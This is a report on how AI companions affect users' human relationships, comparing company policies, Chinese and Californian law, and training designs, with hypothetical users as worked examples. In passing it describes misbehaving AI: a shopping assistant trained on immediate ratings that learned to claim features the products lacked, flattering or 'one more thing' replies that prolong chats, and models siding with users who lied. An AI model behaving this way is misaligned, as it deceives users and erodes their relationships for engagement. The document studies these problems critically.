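The closest evidence is discouraging. In the trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people whose version of ChatGPT most often reminded them of the value of human connection did not report socialising more than the others. Such reminders may still do some good by not making matters worse, since a model that encouraged a lonely user to give up on people could do harm.

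OpenAI could test whether the choice of reply affects how much time attached users spend with other people. It could randomly assign these users to one of two replies that both comply with the policy, such as the sample reply and one that helps the user write a message to a friend, then survey them three months later. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the size of flattery's effect on satisfaction with friends, takes roughly 400 people per group. If 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of attachment, OpenAI would find 800 of them among about 530,000 users, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's audience. It would have to enroll more than 800 because many would not answer the survey.

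### The Model Spec and time spent

The policy on emotional reliance is part of a wider set of rules. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave. In October 2025, OpenAI revised it to make explicit that a model should "support and respect users' real-world relationships". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also describes a commitment, under the heading "No other objectives", to optimise replies "for user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site".

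Anyone can test the first rule, at least roughly, by giving the model scenarios and reading its replies. OpenAI has released a set of such tests for the whole Spec. The second rule is a commitment about the company's intentions in training, and no single reply can show whether OpenAI has kept it. An outsider would need to see which rewards the company trains on and which results it relies on when deciding to launch a new version. OpenAI disclosed some of this after the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

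The commitment also depends on what counts as "non-beneficial", which OpenAI decides. Tomasz's forty minutes a night are beneficial if judged by how connected he feels, but may not be if judged by his relationship with his sister. The commitment also doesn't rule out encouraging people to come back more often, provided OpenAI believes they benefit. The company's internal goal of 5 percent more daily users dates from the same month as its policy on emotional reliance.

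OpenAI acknowledges that its products can differ from the Spec. It aims to write the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, and says that training sometimes teaches behaviour that conflicts with it. The Spec also covers only the model, not product features such as memory. Many of its rules are defaults that users can change, including tone, so a person who wants a more affectionate ChatGPT can ask for one.

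### Anthropic's test of reflection

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and character that the company wants its model, Claude, to have. Claude should not flatter people, or encourage them to use it or rely on it more than is in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it, but should also show that it wants them to have good support from elsewhere.

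OpenAI's definition is based on damage to a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Anthropic's test depends on what the person would think of their own habits, so it makes more allowance for people who need less company than most. It would also count against a habit the person regrets, even if they have lost no friends over it.

The test works least well for devaluation. Someone who has come to find friends tiring because friends have needs may still prefer the AI after careful reflection. But the AI would have helped form the standards behind that preference, a problem Kirk and colleagues call social reward hacking. Practical help raises a different difficulty. Tomasz would happily endorse asking an AI about his dripping tap, because he cannot know that Marta would have lent him a spanner. OpenAI's policy would not cover this case either, since a question about a washer shows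 no sign of attachment.

Anthropic prefers judgement to fixed rules here. The Decoder reports that the company gives "always recommend professional help" on emotional topics as an example of a rule that can backfire. A rule about human contact seems likely to backfire too. A model that ended every conversation about a bad day by recommending friends would irritate people who have friends and hurt people who don't. But judgement is harder to check than a rule, because a tester cannot check it by counting how often the model mentions other people.

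Anthropic also states that Claude is "not designed for emotional support and connection", although some people use it for that. Its post on protecting users' wellbeing focuses on sycophancy and on suicide and self-harm. Reducing sycophancy might indirectly protect friendships, if flattery from AI is what makes friends less satisfying.

### China's ban on replacing social interaction

China has gone further and put the concern into law. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules in December 2025 and issued the final measures with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July and cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide *ongoing emotional interaction*, such as companionship.

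Article 10 of China's interim measures on human-like AI services forbids providers from making the replacement of social interaction a goal of the service, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text. The draft, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), used the phrase "design goal". The new wording may be slightly broader, since a company can adopt a goal after designing the product.

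Both versions concern what a company is trying to do, and few companies try to replace anyone's friends. Chai aimed for long conversations. If those had displaced time its users spent with other people, that would have been a side effect. An inspector who read the company's internal targets would have found conversation length and the number of returning users, and would have had to argue that pursuing these amounted to trying to replace human contact.

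Article 8 covers catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explains the reasoning: an AI that is always patient and positive may change what users expect of people and weaken their social skills. That is close to what this report calls devaluation, and the article names flattery as a cause.

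It is less clear what a regulator would have to prove. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) joins the three parts of the clause with "and". Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), published on a Chinese government website, uses "or". The Chinese wording in 段 and colleagues has no conjunction between them. The regulator must show that relationships suffered if a service breaks the rule only by doing all three, but if any one is enough, excessive flattery alone is an offence and many ordinary chatbots might be at risk.

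The measures also contain more concrete duties. Some would take an outsider minutes to check, and others would take a research project.

| What providers must do | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | Open the app |
| Remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use | Use the app for two hours |
| Let users leave promptly, without prolonging the conversation | Say goodbye many times and read the replies |
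| Offer no virtual partners or relatives to minors | Register as a minor and ask for one |
| Not make replacing social interaction a goal | Inspect internal targets and training rewards |
| Not damage users' real relationships | Compare users' human contact with that of similar people who lack the service |

The rule on leaving best matches a known problem with a practical test. It would forbid the "one more thing" reply, which kept people talking longest in De Freitas's experiment, and a regulator could repeat his audit of goodbyes to check compliance. The two-hour reminder is just as easy to check but would do little for Tomasz, whose forty minutes a night never trigger it.

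Providers must assess the safety of a service themselves before launching it, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers matters such as training data, emergency procedures, complaints, how many users there are, their ages and how long they spend on the service. City-Yuwa's text does not list users' contact with other people, although it has a general clause for other important matters. A regulator could therefore learn that people spend three hours a day with a companion without learning whether they used to spend that time with other people.

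The fines are small. Latham & Watkins says they usually range from about $1,500 to $15,000 for providers that refuse to correct a violation or commit a serious one, and reach at most about $30,000 for violations that harm someone's life or health. The power to order a provider to stop the service is a much greater threat. Companies responded before the rules took effect. Quartz (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao, the most widely used chatbot in China, planned to remove its tool for creating personalised companions, and that Alibaba's Qwen sent users a similar notice. Researchers could ask those users whether they then saw more people, grieved for the companion or found another one.

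### Which chatbots the Chinese rules cover

The final measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, unless they involve ongoing emotional interaction. This exempts most practical tools, even when their help replaces a conversation with a colleague.

Emotional interaction needs a definition. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft China's technical standards. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the AI is recognising the user's emotions, the result affects its replies, and it has a "structured empathetic style". A work assistant that noticed a user's frustration and changed its reply in response might therefore qualify, even if its tone stayed dry.

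The measures also encourage companion services for older people. The draft would have banned services that imitate an older user's relatives, but the final text does not. A company could therefore offer a widow a simulated son who calls every Sunday, if it followed the other rules. If her real son then called less often, Article 8 might apply, but the company would have no record of his calls.

### California's Senate Bill 243

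California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025, two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy on emotional reliance. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee restates it, the law defines a companion chatbot partly as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which is very close to describing a substitute for human contact. But the law's duties concern safety and disclosure, and none requires a company to protect or measure its users' contact with other people.

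Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services, and must publish details of it. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is an AI, repeat a reminder every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material, the Daily Journal reports. China's two-hour reminder applies to adults as well.

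From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the reports must include the number of crisis referrals. This number is hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users are in distress or that the company has become better at detecting distress. Companies must use evidence-based methods to detect suicidal thoughts, but the law does not specify which.

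An earlier version of the bill addressed the causes of excessive use more directly. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required regular audits by independent third parties. The enacted law does neither. An auditor with access to a company's systems might have discovered whether the company trained its chatbot to prolong conversations, which annual counts of referrals will not show.

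Enforcement relies largely on lawsuits. People can sue if they are injured because a company broke the law, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes that the damages could be significant. This gives companies a reason to take the suicide procedures seriously. But if a companion complies with every duty and a user drifts away from their friends because of it, neither the user nor the friends have a claim under this law.

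### Should the law protect friendships?

In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, compares the Chinese draft with the laws of California and New York. Xin argues that the American laws let users decide what kind of relationship to have with an AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. China treats people's social relationships as something the law should protect.

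Anyone who thinks relationships matter only for how they make people feel has good reason to prefer the American approach. Tomasz knows he is talking to a program and feels better for it, so a regulator who objected would be overruling his judgment about his own life. The Chinese aim is easier to defend if relationships are valuable in themselves, or if his sister's interests count too.

The means are harder to defend. The article that protects users' relationships also forbids content that violates "socialist core values", which brings political censorship into conversations that people regard as private. And a provider can only tell that someone depends on a companion by monitoring what they say to it or how long they use it. The draft would have required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence. The final measures don't keep that duty in the same form, but providers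 must still be able to warn of excessive dependence, and when they notice it in users, they must remind them that they are talking to an AI.

In an interview for Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Xin says regulators still have to work out in practice how to balance users' autonomy with their protection. The final wording favours privacy a little more than the draft did, but it also gives providers a reason not to look too closely for dependence, because noticing less of it leaves them with fewer users to remind.

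## Objectives that protect human relationships

China's rules prohibit companies from making it a goal to replace social interaction, but they don't specify what goal to adopt instead. Developers still have to decide what to reward in training and what to check before release. Some well-meant choices would achieve nothing, as a hypothetical example shows.

Ines has ten free hours a week. Before she had an AI companion, she spent six of them with friends and family and four alone. An hour with her companion gives her 3 points of felt relief. An hour with people gives her only 2, because she has to travel, listen and sometimes argue, but it also adds 1 point of lasting good, such as a friendship that will still be there next year. An hour alone gives her nothing. After several studies, Folk (2025) suggests in *When, why and for whom do social chatbots provide feelings of social connection?*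 that AI companions may offer "short-term social satiation at the cost of long-term social fulfilment", and the points follow that pattern.

Now suppose that the companion steers Ines towards whichever week scores highest on its objective.

| Objective | Ines's week | Relief | Lasting good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before AI) | 6 hours with people, 4 alone | 12 | 6 |
| Most relief | 10 with AI | 30 | 0 |
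| Most relief, with at least six hours with people | 6 with people, 4 with AI | 24 | 6 |
| Most relief, with at most four hours with AI | 6 with people, 4 with AI | 24 | 6 |
| Relief plus a bonus below 1 for each hour with people | 10 with AI | 30 | 0 |
| Relief plus a bonus above 1 for each hour with people | 10 with people | 20 | 10 |

If the companion maximises relief, Ines feels better after every hour than she used to, but she stops seeing her friends. Requiring six hours with people lowers her relief by 6 points and preserves all the lasting good she had before.

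The bonus for human contact is less reliable. With a bonus of *w*, an hour with people scores 2 + *w* and an hour with AI scores 3, so the bonus changes nothing unless *w* is greater than 1. At 0.9 Ines still spends all ten hours with the companion, and at 1.1 she spends none with it. The shift would be more gradual in real life, because friends have other plans and a tenth hour with the same person is worth less than the first, but a developer could still add a bonus in good faith and see no effect.

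An hour with people adds exactly 1 point of lasting good, so the threshold also means that the companion sends Ines to her friends only if its developer values a point of lasting good more than a point of relief. No experiment can settle their relative value, because it depends on what relationships are good for. Setting a minimum number of hours with people avoids this question, but the developer still has to choose the minimum. Ines's minimum of six hours was based on her life before AI, and someone who has had a companion since the age of twelve has no such baseline.

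Her neighbour Walter has nobody to see. Ten hours with a companion give him 30 points of relief and no lasting benefit, and no objective in the table can improve on that. A four-hour limit would cut his relief to 12 points. A penalty on each hour would change nothing unless it exceeded 3 points, and then the companion would steer him away altogether, leaving him with no relief. Elizabeth Dunn, who compares chatbots to potato chips, told the Association for Psychological Science that someone who is starving and has only chips should eat them. But nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people, according to the association's article, so Walter's 3 points an hour may be too high.

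All of this assumes that an hour with AI adds no lasting good. If it added 0.6 points, ten hours would give Ines 6, as much as her six hours with people used to, and far more relief. Anyone who still objected would have to cite something her points don't measure, such as what her friends had lost or the value of the friendships themselves. Six hours with people and four with AI would still be better for her, at 8.4 points of lasting good. The true figure is unknown, but in the UBC Psychology trial, two weeks with a chatbot reduced students' loneliness no more than keeping a diary did, which is some reason to expect less than 0.6.

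Developers and researchers have proposed several ways to pursue the better rows of the table, with uneven evidence behind them.

| Design | What researchers have tested on users |
|---|---|
| Ratings given after the outcome is known | Shopping advice, not companionship |
| Checks on human contact against a control group | Two- and three-week academic trials |
| Less relationship-seeking and flattering defaults | Trials of three and four weeks |
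| Time limits and break reminders | Complete breaks from AI |
| AI that prepares people for human contact | Whether people went on to have a conversation they had been avoiding |

### Ratings after the outcome is known

A user who has just received advice can rate only how they expect it to turn out, and the chatbot's words influence that expectation. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this influence by showing the rater an outcome first.

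The main experiment used a chatbot that acted as a shop assistant. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or none. The chatbot had a full list of features, but the customer did not. In ordinary training, the rater, a language model, scored the conversation as soon as it ended. In hindsight training, a simulated customer first decided what to buy, and a language model worked out the result (for example, that the television did not have 8K). The rater, again a language model, then gave its score.

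If *U* stands for how well the purchase turns out, the two scores are roughly

immediate rating = average *U*, given what the customer believes after the chat

hindsight rating = average *U*, given what the simulating model predicts.

The chatbot can raise the immediate rating by making the customer too optimistic. It can't raise the hindsight rating that way, because the simulating model makes its prediction without access to the sales talk, though that prediction may still be wrong.

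Liang and colleagues then had 200 people try the two assistants. Participants asked about the products, chose whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once buyers knew the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
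| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In simulated chats, the assistant trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim features that the products lacked. A developer who looked only at the first row would have missed this and thought the assistants equally good. Hindsight training also had a small effect on other behaviour. It lowered the model's score on a general test of sycophancy from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better), while training on immediate ratings raised it to 0.700.

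This is good evidence that delay can expose bad advice, but companionship is a harder case than shopping. A buyer finds out at once whether a television has 8K, while it takes months to see whether a year of evening chats has weakened a friendship, and many other things affect the friendship too. To simulate that effect, a model would have to predict something that the trials have barely measured.

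Liang and colleagues also define *U* by preferences that stay the same throughout. In their earlier paper on social reward hacking, Kirk and colleagues argue that relationships with AI change people's preferences, so the preferences a developer is trying to satisfy keep shifting. The buyer of the wrong television feels cheated because they still want 8K, but a user who has come to find friends tiring may look back on the year and give the companion five stars.

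A developer could skip the simulation and ask real users for ratings months later, much as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o update. Waiting would correct some errors, since the advantage of warm models was largest after the first session of the month-long British trial. But one rating after three months covers hundreds of replies, so it is hard to tell which of them helped.

### Checking human contact before a release

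A developer could also leave the ratings alone and add two questions to the tests it already runs. It would randomly give users either the new version of the companion or the old one, then ask both groups three months later how much time they spent with other people and how worthwhile that time felt. It needs both questions because either answer can change without the other.

The number of people required depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, a test needs about

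*n* = 16 / *d*²

people in each group. That is 400 for an effect of 0.2, the size Ibrahim's team found, and 1,600 for 0.1, the difference in loneliness after two weeks without ChatGPT. For 0.05 it is 6,400, or 12,800 people in all. Few universities could follow that many for three months, but for a company with 100 million users it is about one in every 8,000.

To detect a harm that both versions cause, the developer could also pay a random group of users to take a break, as Zhao and colleagues did.

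A check like this applies Ines's six-hour minimum to the average user. The developer would hold back a version that reduced human contact by more than an agreed amount. Unlike a personal minimum, the check wouldn't require Walter to see anyone, because he already has no contact with people to lose. A version could still pass on average by helping sociable people while isolating lonely ones, so the developer should also report results separately for people who had little company at the start.

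### Cooler defaults and time limits

In the British trial, colder models reduced attachment but did not improve social health. The evidence for removing flattery is still weak but slightly more promising, because it concerns people's satisfaction with their social lives. A developer who could reduce either warmth or flattery, but not both, should probably reduce flattery.

A default protects only people who keep it. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it would let users choose from several default personalities, and in a blind comparison more than half of participants picked the flattering AI. In the British trial, people with poorer social health intended more strongly to seek AI companionship, so they may be the first to change it. For Walter, a cold default works like a penalty, since a formal assistant relieves loneliness much less in the moment.

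Time limits and reminders act directly on the hours people spend with AI companions. Kirk and colleagues mention a related idea, *friction by design*, which uses small obstacles to discourage people from turning to AI so often that their own abilities decline. The closest evidence is Zhao's trial, but it paid people to stop completely, which is a much stronger treatment than a pop-up they can easily dismiss.

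A limit also frees time without giving people anything to do with it, and people who left Facebook mostly turned to other apps. If Ines spent her six freed hours alone with her phone, she would have 12 points of relief and no lasting good, a worse result than the week the limit was meant to improve.

Limits make the most sense for people who want them. Karen Shen and colleagues at UBC studied hundreds of Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or feared that they were. According to CP24's *It's just been my best friend* (2026), the researchers concluded that such use can disrupt daily life much as other addictions do. UBC Science's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that they partly blame design, and how quickly and easily a chatbot grants almost any request. These posts can't show how common the problem is, but people who write them would probably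 welcome a limit they set themselves.

### Preparing people for difficult conversations

An AI can also help people approach each other. Maheshka, Folk and Dunn (2026) note in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Difficult Conversations* that healthy relationships need difficult conversations, but people are reluctant to begin them. In their experiment, people who used an AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it than people who talked to an AI about an unrelated topic.

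Rehearsing with an agreeable chatbot did not affect people's ratings of the real conversation, even when the real one went differently from the practice. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that the main benefit seems to be working out how to start.

The abstract of *Difficult conversations as self-regulatory conflicts* suggests that people put off conversations even when they expect them to do more good than harm, because the unpleasantness comes during the conversation and the good comes afterwards. The usual explanation, that people are too pessimistic about the result, doesn't cover these cases. Tomasz may be quite sure that he and his sister would feel better for talking about his silence since the spring. If so, telling him again that it would help won't get him to call her, but having a first sentence ready might.

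This is the only design here that could give Walter any lasting good. Suppose he has nobody to see because he fell out with his brother. An hour's rehearsal leads to a phone call, and then to two hours together every week. He then has eight hours with the AI and two with his brother, which give him 28 points of relief instead of 30, and 2 points of lasting good instead of none.

Both groups in the experiment used AI, so chatting alone can't explain the difference between them. But only one group spent the session thinking about the conversation, and planning it on paper might have worked as well. Asking a friend for advice might have too, and that is itself human contact. The ratings are also hard to interpret, because only people who had the conversation could rate it. If preparation persuaded some people to attempt conversations they would otherwise have avoided, the two groups were rating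 different kinds of conversation. The ratings also leave out what the other person thought.

The experiments on apologies suggest that flattery could undo much of the benefit. The Star's *Seeking a sounding board?* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which nearly a dozen leading models took the user's side in personal conflicts 49 percent more often than humans did, even when the user had lied or hurt someone. An ordinary chatbot might get Tomasz to ring his sister but also convince him he has nothing to apologise for.

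A practice partner that argues back should be safer. *Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that plays the other side of a conflict so that users can try out what to say. In *Training Empathetic Communication Skills in Medical Students With a Role-Prompted GPT-4o Chatbot*, 162 students rated their skills higher after one practice conversation with a simulated patient. The study compared these ratings only with the students' own earlier ones, so part of the gain may be confidence rather than skill.

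Preparation should also not include writing the message. American Scientist's *The Psychology of Conflict Avoidance* (2026), an interview about difficult conversations, presents AI as low-stakes practice but adds that messages lose value when AI has helped to write them. An apology is partly evidence of the effort someone put into it, and Tomasz's sister may care more about that effort than the wording.

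### Who decides how much company is enough?

Ines could reply that she knows what she enjoys and never asked an app to look after her friendships. This objection is stronger for someone in distress. One user told CP24 that a chatbot had kept him alive. If a company made his companion colder to improve his social life, it would be taking a serious risk on his behalf.

Leaving things as they are also influences Ines, however, because a companion that maximises relief is already steering her towards spending ten hours a week with it. Kirk and colleagues describe autonomy as making choices that are authentically one's own, and admit that it is hard to tell a legitimate change of preference from undue influence by an AI.

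One answer is for the app to ask Ines at the start how much time she wants to keep for other people, and then help her meet that target. This works until she changes her mind. If she lowers the target from six hours to one after a year, she may have learned something about herself, or the companion may have changed what she expects of people. Asking her again after two weeks away from the companion would help a little, since she would be answering without its nightly comfort. But no procedure can determine for certain whether the earlier or the later Ines should decide.

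Checks before a release avoid most of this difficulty, because they change which companion Ines finds when she opens the app but leave her free to spend all ten hours with it. Someone who believes that only feelings matter will still think the check wastes 6 points of relief. Anyone who also counts her friends' interests will find the check easier to accept, because her friends lose her company without having chosen the app.

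### The privacy cost

To hold Ines to six hours with people, a companion would have to know how she spends her evenings. It could ask her, or read her calendar, location and call log. Those records also include information about her friends, who haven't consented to this. The company would then know what worries her and whom she sees, which many people would consider a worse problem than the one the monitoring was meant to solve.

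A test before a release needs only averages, and 12,800 volunteers can supply them. The company can also ask in a way that protects each answer. Suppose it wants to know whether people saw a friend this week. Everyone tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails toss again and say yes or no according to the second toss. No single "yes" then reveals anything certain, but the company can recover the true share *s* from the share *y* who said yes:

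*s* = 2*y* − 0.5

If 60 percent say yes, about 70 percent saw a friend. This estimate is less precise, so the company needs at least four times as many people for an equally exact answer. Large developers can recruit that many. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the result would apply most directly to people willing to discuss their social lives.

### What it would cost companies

If a company earns money from the time people spend in its app, it loses 60 percent of its revenue from Ines when she cuts her AI use from ten hours to four. A flat subscription removes that direct loss, but the company still wants her to renew, and a rival app that maximises relief will probably feel better in the free trial. Rehearsal is even less attractive commercially, because if the tool gets Tomasz talking to his sister within twenty minutes, he can close it.

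Some developers may accept this, as the makers of the wellbeing app Flourish apparently did when they let users leave without pleading with them to stay. Most would find it easier if their competitors had to do the same. If China added a comparison of users' contact with other people to its safety assessments, every large provider there would face the same pressure, and the comparison would cost little compared with building the model.

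### Counting contact can fail too

Human contact is also a proxy for lasting good, and rewarding it would expose it to Goodhart's law. A companion trained to increase the hours its user spends with people could succeed without doing the user any lasting good. It could send Ines to sit in a café with acquaintances who look at their phones, or encourage a woman to spend more evenings with a boyfriend who despises her.

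Self-reports add another weakness because a companion that talks to Ines every night can influence how she remembers her week, just as the shop assistant influenced what customers expected of a television. If training rewarded the model when she reported a fuller social life, it might learn to get such reports by reminding her of last month's dinner. Her friends' answers would be harder to influence, though researchers would need their consent.

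For these reasons, human contact is safer as a check on finished models than as a reward during training. The check becomes less reliable if a developer can keep testing new versions until one passes. If the test catches four in five versions that reduce human contact, a developer who tries five such versions has a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one through. An outside body could prevent this by running the test itself, or by requiring the developer to publish every version it tested, including those that failed.
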